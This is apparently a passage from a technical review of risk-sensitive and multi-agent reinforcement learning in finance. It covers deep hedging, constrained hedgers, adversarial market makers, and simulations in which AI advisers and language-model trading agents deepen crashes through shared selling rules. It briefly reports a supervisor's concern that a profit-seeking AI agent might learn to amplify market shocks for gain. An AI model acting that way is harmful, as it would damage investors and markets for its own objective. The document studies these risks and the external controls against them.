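| Method | What it limits | Average cost against the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| HASAC | Nothing | Far above it |
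| MACPO | Average cost | Above it in most tasks |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | Average cost | Occasionally above it in three tasks |
| Constrained-HASAC | Average cost | Within it in all six |
| The new method | CVaR of cost | Within it in all six |

The new method also earned more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian in every task. A stricter risk level lowered both cost and reward.

The most informative comparison is with Constrained-HASAC, a control that Liu and colleagues built to limit only the average cost. Both it and the CVaR version stayed within the threshold in all six tasks, but the CVaR version had lower costs in four of them, so the tail constraint probably adds some margin. However, Liu and colleagues mainly measure average cost per episode and don't report how often single episodes broke the limit, so the experiment doesn't show whether the CVaR constraint made serious violations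 rarer, which is the main reason to use one.

The method also assumes that the team's cost is a weighted sum of the individual agents' costs. This is reasonable for the joints of one body, but it fits badly when two actions are harmless separately and dangerous together, as when two cars enter the same gap.

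## Hedging and market-making agents trained against large losses

Financial losses are measured in money, so researchers can measure a trading agent's worst outcomes directly instead of relying on wins or average scores. A hedging agent trades to offset a risk its firm already holds. A market-making agent quotes prices to other traders and takes on new risk with every trade. Both can lose heavily when the price moves against their positions.

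### A desk that has sold an option

Suppose a bank's trading desk sells a call option, which gives the buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike, on a set date. If the share ends above the strike, the desk owes the difference. The desk can protect itself by holding shares, whose gain offsets the payment, but it has to keep adjusting how many it holds as the price changes and the date approaches.

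The textbook method for hedging options is delta hedging. The desk holds delta shares per option, where delta is the change in the option's price when the share price moves by 1. This removes the risk entirely in the standard Black–Scholes model, where trading is free and continuous and prices never jump. A real desk pays to trade, trades only at intervals and faces price jumps, so delta hedging leaves some risk.

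In a simple example, a desk sells a call option for 0.60 that expires tomorrow, with the share price and the strike both at 100. Tomorrow the share price will be 110 with probability 5%, 100 with probability 90% and 90 with probability 5%. The desk pays a fee of 0.10 for each share it buys. If it holds $h$ shares, its loss is $9.4 - 9.9h$ if the price rises, $0.1h - 0.6$ if it stays the same and $10.1h - 0.6$ if it falls.

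Shares earn nothing on average here and cost money to buy. The average loss is therefore $0.1h - 0.1$, and a risk-neutral agent has no reason to hedge, so it holds no shares. It makes 0.10 on average but loses 9.40 one day in twenty. An agent that minimises 95% CVaR holds half a share, which halves its average profit to 0.05 but cuts the worst loss to 4.45, whichever way the price moves.

Hans Bühler and colleagues turned this idea into a general method, deep hedging, in 2019. As *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026) explains, the method treats hedging as a sequence of decisions to optimise, where the older approach solves an equation for the option's price. The agent looks for the policy that minimises

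$$\rho\Big(Z - \sum_t \delta_t (S_{t+1} - S_t) + C\Big),$$

where $Z$ is the payment owed on the option, $\delta_t$ is the number of shares held, $S_t$ is the share price and $C$ is the total cost of trading. A neural network chooses $\delta_t$ from the current prices, the time left and the present holding. Training runs the network over many price paths, computes the final loss on each, applies $\rho$ to the whole set and adjusts the network to lower the result. With 95% CVaR and 1,000 paths, the worst 50 drive each adjustment.

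The measure $\rho$ must be convex, a looser requirement than coherence. The risk of a weighted average of two positions must not exceed the same weighted average of their risks, but risk may more than double when a position doubles, which makes sense if large positions are harder to sell. CVaR and entropic risk are convex, but VaR is not.

Differences in starting cash can distort comparisons of CVaR, because each extra unit of cash lowers a desk's CVaR by one unit, however well the desk hedges. *Deep kernel hedging* (2026) therefore warns against comparing the CVaR of its two kinds of hedger, which start with different amounts. Its new method had the lowest tail loss among agents trained on CVaR for the same options, but that test included only learned hedgers.

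### A test on real option prices

Delta hedging is a more useful benchmark because trading desks already use it. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker* (2026) trained agents on S&P 500 options from 1996 to 2017 and tested them on 2018 to 2023. The training years include the 2008 financial crisis, and the test years include the crash of March 2020. The learned agent's 95% CVaR was a loss of 77.7, about 3.1% smaller than the 80.2 for delta hedging. Most of the gain came in volatile, falling markets. Agents trained on historical prices reduced tail losses more than agents trained in any of the study's other environments.

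This is encouraging, but the effect is small and hard to separate from luck. The result is an average over five training runs. Comparing those runs shows how much training varies, but not how the agent would do in a different six years. A desk that sells monthly options has 72 expiries in six years, and only three or four of them fall in the worst 5%.

### Tail-Safe

A 3% reduction doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within its firm's limits on borrowing or trade size. *Tail-Safe Hedging* (Zhang, 2025) therefore combines a CVaR objective with a separate program that checks every trade. The system hedges S&P 500 positions together with instruments tied to the VIX, an index of expected market volatility.

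The learning part uses distributional reinforcement learning. Its network also takes a level $\tau$ between 0 and 1 and returns the result that a fraction $\tau$ of outcomes fall below, so $\tau = 0.01$ gives the result that only 1% of outcomes fall below. Averaging over the lowest levels gives the CVaR, and PPO, the training method from the laboratory games, trains the policy to choose trades that reduce it. Training starts with the worst 10% of results and narrows to about the worst 2.5%, while a penalty discourages large changes in the policy.

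The narrow tail makes the estimate noisy. If the program draws 64 levels uniformly at random, on average only 1.6 fall in the worst 2.5%. Tail-Safe draws low levels more often, with a density proportional to $e^{-\tau/T}$, and weights each draw to compensate. At $T = 1$, the worst 2.5% of levels receive about 3.9% of the draws. A controller adjusts $T$ during training to keep this share near a target.

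This method samples the learned tail more densely but doesn't add crashes to the simulated market. If the training paths contain few crashes, the network has little data for estimating that part of the distribution, and sampling that estimate more often won't make it more accurate.

The checking part writes each limit as a function $h$ that is positive while the agent respects the limit. For a leverage cap of 10, $h$ is 10 minus the current leverage. In simplified form, each trade must then satisfy

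$$h_{t+1} \ge (1-\kappa)\,h_t.$$

With leverage at 8 and $\kappa = 0.25$, the next trade can raise leverage to at most 8.5, so leverage rises more slowly as it nears the cap. Other rules limit the size of trades and how fast they change, keep exposure close to a target, and require each trade to agree in direction with a set of signals. The program finds the permitted trade closest to the one the agent proposed and records for auditors which rule forced any change.

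Zhang reports no violations whenever the program finds a solution with zero slack. This is close to true by definition, because slack is the amount by which the program relaxes a limit when it can't satisfy all of them. The accompanying proof also assumes a bound on how far the market can depart from the program's model in one step. That assumption is least likely to hold in a crash, when falling prices can push leverage over the cap before there is any trade to block. A smaller flaw is that the signal rule, as written, requires agreement to exceed a positive threshold, so making no trade breaks it.

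### What the objective and the limits contribute

Zhang tested the system in a simulated market where large orders cost more and move the price. Some scenarios resembled the training conditions, while others changed the pattern of option prices, pushed the correlation between shares and volatility to extremes, made trades more costly or put the portfolio close to expiry. Zhang mainly compared the system with a version that had the limits but no learning, using the same price paths.

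In the plots, the worst 1–3% of results improve while the middle of the distribution stays about the same. The paper gives no CVaR figures, so the size of the improvement is unknown. It also mentions samples of 200 and 400 paths, and the worst 2.5% of 200 is only five paths. Tests with parts of the system removed show only the direction of the change:

| Version | Tail loss, compared with the full system | Effect on the limits |
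|---|---|---|
| Average objective with the same limits | Higher | Limits still hold |
| No signal rule or tightening near expiry | Higher near expiry | Program finds a valid trade less often |
| Levels drawn evenly | Higher | Little change |
| No penalty on policy changes | Higher | Little change |

The most informative comparison, with the average objective, suggests that the limits stop forbidden trades but do little to reduce losses from permitted trades, which the CVaR objective helps reduce. The limits also seem to reduce tail losses when an option is about to expire. Zhang didn't test a CVaR agent without any limits, so the full contribution of the limits remains unmeasured.

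*Tail-Safe Stochastic-Control SPX-VIX Hedging* (2025) puts a CVaR term into the same calculation as the limits, so tail risk affects the choice among permitted trades at every step, not just during training.

### Market makers and their stock

A market maker offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. If it buys a share at 99 and sells it at 101, it earns 2. If traders only sell to it, it ends up holding stock, often just before the price falls, because better-informed traders sell first.

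In many simulations the price has no tendency to rise or fall, so holding stock costs nothing on average and a risk-neutral agent has no reason to limit how much it holds. The usual remedy subtracts $\zeta H^2$ from the reward at each step, where $H$ is the stock held. This penalizes variance, because the variance of the change in the stock's value over one step is $H^2$ times the variance of the price change. But $\zeta$ is fixed in advance, so if volatility doubles, the penalty for the same holding stays the same even though the variance quadruples.

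In 2020, Thomas Spooner and Rahul Savani trained a market maker against an adversary, a second learner that sets the market conditions and gains whatever the market maker loses. *ARL-Based Multi-Action Market Making with Hawkes Processes and Variable Volatility* (Wang, Ventre and Polukarov, 2024) builds on this method. Its adversary chooses how fast the price drifts, how often orders arrive and how quickly the chance of a trade falls as a quote moves away from the market price. The drift can range from −5 to 5 per unit of time. If the market maker holds $H$ units, the most harmful drift costs it $5|H|$ per unit of time on average. A risk-neutral agent trained this way therefore learns to avoid large holdings as if it paid a charge on them.

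Training against an adversary resembles optimising a risk measure, because every coherent risk measure, such as CVaR, is the highest average loss over some set of probability distributions. With an adversary, the set contains the markets it can create. The choice of set strongly affects what the agent learns. An adversary that controls only the drift never produces a sudden jump. One that raises volatility without changing the drift or the order flow leaves the average result unchanged, so a risk-neutral agent learns nothing from it.

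Gao, Lui and Hernandez-Leal (2021), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Agents for Trading Markets*, used both methods at once, training a risk-averse trader against a risk-seeking adversary. The trader's exponential objective is approximately

$$E[R] + \frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}(R)$$

for small $\beta$, where $R$ is the total reward and a negative $\beta$ penalises variance. (The expansion needs a logarithm that the printed objective leaves out.) One of their adversarial algorithms provably converges to an equilibrium, but only under strong assumptions, and the more practical one has no such guarantee.

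### Does the adversary reduce risk?

Wang and colleagues trained market makers in a fixed market, in markets with random conditions and against the strategic adversary, then tested all of them in the fixed market. The table shows mean final wealth and its standard deviation for agents that always quote both prices:

| Training | No penalty on stock | Penalty $\zeta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed market | 2.19 ± 3.26 | 2.36 ± 2.74 |
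| Random conditions | 2.94 ± 3.71 | 2.57 ± 2.39 |
| Strategic adversary | 3.86 ± 3.73 | 2.34 ± 2.09 |

The study emphasises the Sharpe ratio, the mean divided by the standard deviation, which was highest with the strategic adversary under all seven penalty settings. Without a penalty, the ratio rose because the agent earned more, even though its results became slightly more variable. With the penalty in the right-hand column, the average barely changed and the standard deviation fell by 24%. Adversarial training made the agent less risky in that case as measured by standard deviation, but the study doesn't report tail losses.

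A second test supposedly raised volatility from 2 to 200. In the setting without a penalty, an agent trained at 2 had a standard deviation of 3.29 at both levels, which can't be right. With the study's time step of 0.005, holding one unit for a single step at a volatility of 200 gives a standard deviation of about 14, and these agents typically ended with one or two units. The wealth calculation probably never used the higher volatility, so the test doesn't show that the agent can cope with turbulent markets.

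### Competing market makers

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (Wang, Ventre and Polukarov, 2025), a later study by the same researchers, put several learning market makers in one simulated market. Its adversary controlled volatility and the number of orders. Agent A, trained under that adversary, earned 506 on its own in a fixed market and 626 with the adversary in control, a 24% rise that a stress test shouldn't produce. The adversary had learned to harm a simple benchmark market maker that was penalized for holding stock. It could do that by sending more orders, which gave Agent A more trades. The adversary could raise order flow to at most 25% above the fixed market's level, close to the rise in profit.

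The competition results are more useful. The researchers paired A with an agent called B1, which sought its own profit, and with B2, which they trained to reduce A's profit:

| Agents in the market | Profit | Average spread | Steps in which both lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 506 | 4.96 | – |
| A and B1 | 193 and 275 | 4.62 | 10.4% |
| A and B2 | 81 and 261 | 4.01 | 15.3% |
| Two copies of B1 | 219 and 223 | 4.24 | 12.1% |

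The spread is the gap between the buying and selling prices, so customers got the best prices when B2 competed with A. The two agents also lost money at the same time more often. Under pressure from B2, A cut its share of trades to 16%, and its stock varied much less. B2 took over most of the trading and risk, so A's caution moved risk to B2 as well as reducing A's own. The study counts simultaneous losses but doesn't measure their size, so it can't show whether severe joint losses became more likely.

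### A trading desk with two agents

Penalising a market maker for holding inventory can also lead it to stop quoting. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (Lejmi, 2026) cites an earlier agent with such a penalty that declined to quote in 61% to 98% of steps. Not quoting reduces the agent's risk, just as switching to hare does for a player in the stag hunt.

Lejmi's agents trade five-minute bets on whether Bitcoin's price will rise, using recorded orders from the prediction market Polymarket. Lejmi capped inventory at four units and, in some versions, stopped the agent from opening new positions after a set loss. On markets it had not seen, a single agent with these controls lost 9.6 ticks (the smallest price step) per episode, compared with 46.1 for the earlier design. During training, it declined to quote in 4.4% of steps, compared with 19.2% for the earlier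 design. It also had more information and more possible quotes, so the risk controls may not explain these differences.

Lejmi then split the job between a quoter, which earned the spread on each trade, and a risk manager, which bore the later gains and losses on the stock and could close positions. This design did worst, losing 72.3 ticks per episode, because the quoter's reward did not discourage trades that left the risk manager with a loss. Lejmi tried two fixes. One gave each agent a share of the desk's total result, and the other penalized the quoter when the price moved against the desk soon after a trade.

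| Rewards | Losing episodes out of 48 |
|---|---|
| Split only | 45 |
| Split, with a share of the total | 39 |
| Split, with a charge for later price moves | 6 |
| Both repairs, with a loss limit and the charge phased in | 8 |

The charge removed most of the large losses as well as the small ones, although neither agent was minimising a tail measure. It worked by charging each agent for the cost of its own bad trades. This supports the economist's view that pricing harm correctly can replace a risk measure, at least when someone can trace the harm to a particular trade.

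The evidence is still limited. Lejmi trained each design once, tested on a single day and left out trading fees. The two best designs gained only 2.8 and 1.4 ticks per episode, and fees could wipe out those gains.

### Held-out prices and live trading

The studies differ in how closely their tests resemble a real market in trouble:

| Study | Test prices | Severe conditions | Do the agent's trades move the price? |
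|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Simulated | Invented stress scenarios | Yes, in the simulated exchange |
| *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker* | Historical, 2018–2023 | Crash of March 2020 | No, the prices are historical |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | Simulated | Volatility test, probably faulty | No |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Simulated | Adversary, which raised profits | No |
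| Lejmi | Recorded orders from one day | None chosen deliberately | Partly, but recorded traders don't respond |

Only the options study tests an agent on a real crash, and only Zhang's market includes both a lasting effect of the agent's trades on prices and other traders who can respond. No study in the table combines a real crash with such a market, and none reports results from live trading, so evidence that these objectives prevent large losses in practice is still missing.

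Historical prices don't respond to the agent's trades, and this matters most for hedging. The desk in the option example has to buy shares as the price rises and sell them as it falls. Its selling can't worsen a crash in historical data, but a large desk's selling may do so in a real market, especially if other desks are selling for the same reason.

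## Simulated markets in which many agents follow the same risk rules

Selling shares in a falling market protects a portfolio as long as other investors are willing to buy them. If many investors follow the same rule, they all have to sell at once, which pushes the price down further and forces them to sell again. A risk rule that makes an individual agent safer can therefore make the market more dangerous when many agents follow it. Two simulations from autumn 2026 quantify this effect for AI agents.

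### From a risk limit to a falling price

A common risk rule is the volatility target. The investor measures how much prices have moved lately and adjusts its holdings to keep the portfolio's expected volatility at a set level. If the target is 12% a year and measured volatility rises from 12% to 16%, the investor cuts its position to 12/16 of its previous size by selling a quarter of its shares. A VaR limit has much the same effect because VaR is proportional to volatility when returns are roughly normal. A portfolio that was at its limit would also have to shrink by a quarter.

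That is a tiny order if only one household places it. But if investors with this rule own 10% of all shares, together they have to sell 2.5% of the market. That is more than six days of normal trading, assuming shares change hands once a year on average. Their selling lowers prices, which raises measured volatility, so they have to sell again to meet the target. No investor's own VaR or CVaR measures this risk, as was also the case for the ten agents that all used policy A.

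Other rules respond to losses instead of volatility. With portfolio insurance, which was popular in the 1980s, investors sell shares as their portfolio falls toward a floor. In a simple version, an investor with 100 and a floor of 80 has a cushion of 20 and holds three times that amount, or 60, in shares. If share prices fall by 10%, the shares are worth 54, total wealth is 94 and the cushion is 14. Three times the cushion is now 42, so the investor sells 12 in shares.

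The total effect depends on how much further each round of selling pushes the price. If a fall of 1% causes enough selling to lower the price by another $\kappa$%, an initial fall $\Delta p_0$ grows to

$$\Delta p_0(1+\kappa+\kappa^2+\dots)=\frac{\Delta p_0}{1-\kappa}.$$

At $\kappa = 0.5$ the fall doubles, at 0.8 it is five times as large, and at 1 it has no limit. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, breaks $\kappa$ into parts for a market where the price moves in proportion to sales:

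$$\kappa = \pi\,\varepsilon\,\alpha\,\frac{\lambda}{D}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the market that the agents hold, $\pi$ is the fraction of their wealth under the rule, $\varepsilon$ is how much they sell for a given fall, and $\lambda/D$ is how far a given sale moves the price. The portfolio insurer sells 12% of its wealth after a 10% fall, so its $\varepsilon$ is 1.2. If such investors hold a tenth of the market, they sell 1.2% of it. If that sale lowers the price by another 5%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. A rule that cuts holdings more sharply after a loss protects the agent using it better but also raises $\varepsilon$.

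Shared selling rules have contributed to market falls before. In October 1987, portfolio-insurance formulas covered $60–90 billion of shares, and a handful of institutions did a large share of the selling. In August 2007, quantitative funds with similar holdings lost money as they cut their positions together. In a 2004 model by Jon Danielsson, Hyun Song Shin and Jean-Pierre Zigrand, prices become more volatile when regulators apply VaR limits uniformly. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes a milder case from the second half of 2026, when hedge funds that were reducing their borrowing helped push up French government bond yields, with limited effect on other markets.

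### How Kohli's agents decide and trade

Kohli's model applies this mechanism to AI agents that manage household portfolios. A client asks a question in an app, and the agent reads the news, proposes an allocation, checks the risk and trades. The simulated market has cash and shares in 20 large US companies. The shares' underlying price changes come from real returns from 1990 to 2022, which Kohli reshuffled in blocks of about 20 days so that turbulent days stay together.

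On each simulated day, an agent goes through four steps:

1. It forms a view of each share. The view combines an opinion common to all AI models, an opinion specific to the company that provides its model, something particular to the client, and a tendency to expect recent returns to continue.
2. If the client talks to it that day, it updates its target portfolio, tilting it towards the shares it favours. The chance of a conversation is 10% after a day without any price change and rises by 15 percentage points for each standard deviation that the market moved. After a move of four standard deviations, it is 70%.
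3. It checks the portfolio's risk, whether or not the client has been in touch. Half of the agents have a volatility target, and 30% have a drawdown cut.
4. It trades at once to close the gap between the portfolio and the target.

The volatility target multiplies the client's shares by

$$\ell=\min\{1,\ \sigma^\star/\hat\sigma\},$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the portfolio's measured volatility and $\sigma^\star$ is 0.2 times the proportion that the client normally holds in shares. A client who normally holds 60% in shares has a target of 12%. The drawdown cut halves the client's holdings once the portfolio has fallen more than 15% from its peak, and restores them when the shortfall is down to half that level.

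The agents' trades then move prices. For each share,

$$F_t=(1-\psi)F_{t-1}+q_t,\qquad d_t=Y\,\hat\sigma_t\,\mathrm{sign}(F_t)\sqrt{|F_t|}.$$

The agents' net buying $q_t$ is measured in days of normal trading volume. The backlog that the market has not yet absorbed, $F_t$, shrinks by 5% a day ($\psi = 0.05$). The result, $d_t$, is how far the agents have pushed the price from where it would otherwise be. With $Y = 1$ and a daily volatility of 1%, selling a full day's volume lowers the price by 1%. At a volatility of 3%, the same sale lowers it by 3%, so selling lowers the price most when the market is already turbulent. Because of the square root, selling four times as much only doubles the effect.

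Kohli measures the damage by synchronized liquidation at risk, the five-day fall caused by the agents that is exceeded only 1% of the time:

$$\mathrm{SLaR}_{99}=-Q_{0.01}\big(d^{\text{idx}}_{t+5}-d^{\text{idx}}_t\big)\times 10^4.$$

$Q_{0.01}$ is the value that only 1% of outcomes fall below, $d^{\text{idx}}$ is the average of $d$ over the 20 shares, and the factor of 10,000 converts the result to basis points (hundredths of a percent). This is a VaR for the whole market, so it is more relevant to systemic loss than any measure of a single trader's results. Like any VaR, it does not measure how far the worst outcomes fall below the cutoff.

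### Fast reactions and common rules

Tail liquidation was 62 basis points when agents held 1% of the market, 141 when they held 5% and 216 when they held 15%. Ordinary volatility hardly changed, at 19.5% a year without agents and 19.7% when they held 15% of the market, so a supervisor that watched only volatility would have missed the rise in tail liquidation.

To test how much constant monitoring matters, Kohli gave the same opinions to an older kind of automated adviser, which checks each client's risk only at a review every 21 trading days, with different clients reviewed on different days. The AI agents caused 1.47 to 1.90 times as much tail liquidation, depending on their share of the market. The direction is plausible because staggered reviews spread out the selling, but the size is uncertain. At a 5% share, the ratio was 1.82 ± 0.79, based on only three simulated economies. Baseline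 tail liquidation at that share also varied, from 141 basis points in this set of runs to 195 in another. Kohli's tests of remedies are more reliable because they compare the same economy with and without each change.

One might expect the main danger to be that so many agents use the same AI model. In September 2026 a single provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use. Kohli calculates how many independent investors the agents' opinions amount to:

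$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{(1-h)\,[\rho+(1-\rho)H]}.$$

Here $h$ is the share of a view that is specific to the client (0.4), $\rho$ is the share of the models' opinions that is common to all providers (0.48), and $H$ measures how concentrated the providers are (0.66). The result is 2.0, even with millions of clients. An unlimited number of equally small providers would raise it only to 3.5.

Yet spreading the agents evenly over ten providers left tail liquidation unchanged. In this model, agents mostly act on their opinions by moving money from one share to another, so agents that agree crowd into the same shares without selling the market as a whole. Market-wide selling comes from the risk rules, which stay the same when the provider changes.

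This result depends on how Kohli builds the agents' opinions. If the agents' models made them all pessimistic about shares in general, they would sell together. Kohli tested something close to this by making one provider's models wrongly pessimistic for five days. The market fell by 105 basis points when that provider served 80% of the agents and by 19 basis points when it served 10%, so a variety of models does protect the market against an error in one of them.

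### What reduced the selling

The successful remedies changed the risk rules or the speed of trading:

| Change to the agents | Change in tail liquidation |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | +0.2% |
| More personalised opinions | +3% to +6% |
| Random noise added to opinions | up to +12% |
| Trades staged over five days | −24% |
| Participation breaker | −35% |
| Varied risk settings | −52% |
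| Staged trades, breaker and varied settings together | −63% |

With varied settings, agents have different volatility targets, drawdown thresholds and lookback periods for estimating risk. The participation breaker caps the agents' combined trading at 10% of daily volume once it passes 20%. The breaker was active on 14.6% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% in the combined version, because the other two changes had already spread out the selling.

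The best remedy depends on the rule. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the settings across agents reduced tail liquidation by 65%, while staging trades reduced it by 19%. A volatility target responds mainly to turbulence from outside the group, and trading more slowly doesn't change that signal. When every agent had a drawdown cut, staging trades reduced tail liquidation by 34%, and varying the settings had no clear effect. A drawdown cut produces one large sale, which does less damage when split into smaller ones.

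Most of the harm in Kohli's baseline comes from agents reacting to the same outside shock on the same day, and the feedback loop adds little. Even in a harsher version where price impact was proportional to sales and every agent had a risk rule, the estimated $\kappa$ reached only 0.06, which adds about 6% to a fall. A forecasting test supports this. Kohli simulated 240 varied economies and used the first half of each to predict tail liquidation in the second. An index built from the agents' combined trading, market volatility and price impact explained 56% of the variation, and including $\kappa$ did not improve the prediction. The agents' share of the market explained 23%, and the concentration of providers explained none.

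The loop can still cause a collapse if the market becomes thin enough. When Kohli made other traders withdraw more strongly during stress, one of three baseline economies collapsed as the agents pushed prices down without limit. All three economies with the combined remedy stayed stable.

The added stability did not clearly reduce clients' risk-adjusted returns. Across 14 variations of the model, the estimated effect ranged from a loss of 1.03 percentage points a year to a gain of 2.73, and none of the estimates was distinguishable from zero. The range is wide, so a moderate loss remains possible.

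### Replaying the crash of 2020

Kohli also replaced the reshuffled returns with the actual daily returns from seven periods of stress, let the agents react, and added the effect of their trades to the price. The 20 shares fell by 39.7% in the crash of early 2020. With agents holding 10% of the market, the fall would have been about 8.6 percentage points deeper, or about 48% in total. With agents holding 5%, it would have been 6.1 points deeper.

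Slower declines turned out differently:

| Period | Fall without agents | Added by agents holding 10% (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1998, collapse of the hedge fund LTCM | 25.3% | 253 |
| 2008 financial crisis | 67.8% | −148 |
| 2011 euro crisis | 18.8% | 178 |
| 2020 crash | 39.7% | 858 |
| 2022 bear market | 17.8% | −15 |

In 2008 the agents' selling pushed prices down by about 6% at one point, but it did not make the market's lowest point any lower, because they sold early and had started buying back by then. In a fast crash, they have no time to start buying back.

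The estimate for 2020 is a thought experiment and is less certain than its precise figure suggests. It assumes everyone else would have behaved the same way, but bargain hunters might have bought more or market makers might have withdrawn. The historical prices also include the effects of selling by real volatility-targeting funds, which the replay neither removes nor changes. With the combined remedy, the added fall was 252 ± 263 basis points, so the remedy clearly helped, but the size of the remaining effect is unknown.

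The sizes in basis points depend on the assumed law of price impact. With half the impact, baseline tail liquidation was 93 basis points, and with one and a half times the impact it was 309. The agents' share of the market and the proportion with each risk rule are also assumptions, because data on trading by such agents do not yet exist at scale. The benefit of the combined remedy varied less, staying between 59% and 70% in all 14 variations. But every variation used the same 20 large shares and treated other investors as passive, so none shows what would happen in a bond market or against traders who anticipate the agents' sales.

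### Language models that sell when they are losing

Kohli's agents follow written rules. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested language models that choose their own trades. They showed GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash a series of market snapshots, each with a share's recent prices and the state of a 300-share position, and asked for an order to buy, sell or hold.

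Without any news, Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% in five minutes and the position was already losing money. This resembles a stop-loss, an order to sell once a loss reaches a set level, although the prompt included no such rule. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had only just acquired its shares, but sold in up to a third of cases once it was losing money.

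Wang and Saxena then put up to 800 agents with these habits into a simulated market for a single stock worth $100 a share. Each agent holds 300 shares and makes a decision every four minutes, at staggered times. The other important participants, value traders, buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100. The price settles roughly where their buying matches the selling, so an outside programme that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, should lower it by about $2.50. In the simulation, the price fell by 2.6% and recovered.

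Four hundred agents also hold 120,000 shares in total. If they all sold within one four-minute cycle, they would sell 500 shares a second, enough to lower the price by another $6 or so. Selling the same number of shares more slowly would lower the price less.

In Wang and Saxena's simulation, adding agents turns a fall that the market could absorb into a crash. They define a flash crash as a fall of at least 5% within the hour. The outside programme never caused one by itself, but it caused one in 32% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents in the market and in 94% with 300. With 800, the price fell by at least 10% in 98% of runs. Gemini agents did some buying as the price fell, so it took 600 of them to produce a crash in 58% of runs. Luna agents made no difference at any number.

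The researchers also simulated a larger sale, similar to the one in the flash crash of 2010, which lowered the price by 9.2% without any agents. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 agents:

| Agents and controls | After the smaller sale | After the 2010-sized sale |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Luna | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Gemini | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek | 6.7% | 17.3% |
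| DeepSeek, with the US exchanges' trading pause | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek, with hard limits | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek, with an order freeze | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The larger crash deepened to 35.9% when DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes. Like Kohli's comparison with monthly reviews, this suggests that reacting quickly is itself dangerous when many agents react alike.

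Mixing the three models reduced the larger crash from 17.3% to 12.8%, which seems to contradict Kohli's finding that more providers don't help. In Kohli's simulation, the models supply opinions and a separate rule determines when to sell. Here the model decides when to sell, so replacing some DeepSeek agents with Luna agents removes sellers. Variety among agents can help when it affects the decision to sell, but the result depends on which agents are added. When Wang and Saxena told different Luna agents to act as different kinds of investor, the momentum traders among them sold as prices fell. The smaller sale then caused a crash in every run with 400 agents, whereas it had caused none when all the agents had the same prompt.

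These results are less certain for Gemini than for DeepSeek. Each probability comes from only nine answers, and Gemini rarely sold on price alone. When Wang and Saxena resampled the answers, the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents caused a crash ranged from 0% to 100%. For 400 DeepSeek agents, the larger crash stayed between 15.8% and 18.1%. The effect on the smaller sale also depends on a thin market. With twice as many value traders, the price fell by only 2.2% even with 400 DeepSeek agents.

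### Stopping an agent or selling its shares

The hard limits in the table work outside the language model, so the agent cannot override them. They cap each position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. The order freeze is a separate program that blocks new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall. Both kept DeepSeek agents from deepening the larger crash.

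When agents followed a stop-loss rule, selling their shares at the 3% threshold instead of keeping them, the 2010-sized sale made the price fall by more than half in all 150 runs. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past the threshold. The order freeze was in place, but the stop-loss orders bypassed it. Both rules use the same threshold and look equally cautious when only one account is considered.

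When an agent stops selling, its investor keeps a losing position. In this market, holding is nearly always the right choice because value traders return and bring the price back within minutes. Wang and Saxena also tested a case where bad news lowered the share's true value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price a further 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their investors ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held. With the hard limits and the freeze, the price ended almost exactly at the new value. But each run lasts an hour, so none tests a decline that goes on for months, in which an agent that is not allowed to sell could lose far more than one with a stop-loss.

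The freeze also interrupts ordinary trading. In a calm hour, it halted a market of 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times on average, because the agents' own trades moved the price enough to trigger it. Deployers can reduce false halts by allowing larger price moves before the freeze begins.

US and EU rules already require conventional trading firms to have comparable controls. US brokers must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and EU firms must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Wang and Saxena examined the published code of seven academic trading designs and found no stop-loss or position limit outside the language model. These designs are research prototypes, so the finding is weak evidence about what commercial firms use.

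*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated classic laboratory experiments on herding with language models in place of human subjects. The AI agents relied mostly on their own information and followed the crowd less than humans do, which could mean fewer price bubbles. However, they could be induced to herd when explicitly guided to maximise profit, because following others was sometimes the profitable choice. The experiments concern what agents infer from each other's trades. They don't cover agents that sell together because a risk limit or a loss forces them to, so the results are compatible with the crashes in both simulations.

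None of the agents in Kohli's or Wang and Saxena's markets learns. An agent trained to minimise the CVaR of its own losses would probably also learn to sell when volatility rises, because its tail losses grow then. Such agents might also learn to sell slightly before the others, which would make the timing worse.

### What supervisors have said

The Bank of England has discussed these risks for several years, first as a possibility and more recently as something to test. In the speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024), an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents based on neural networks could make markets brittle and highly correlated. Hall also warned that a profit-seeking agent might learn to amplify shocks because unstable markets offer the largest gains. Hall was describing risks from future systems and did not see them in the market at the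 time.

Hall also pointed out that similar risk-management and stop-loss practices can make agents act alike. Yet in the same speech, Hall recommended tightly monitored stop-loss limits for every trading agent, along with a kill switch and tests in simulated markets with many agents. Wang and Saxena's stop-loss result shows how a limit that supervisors would welcome at one firm can cause the simultaneous selling they fear.

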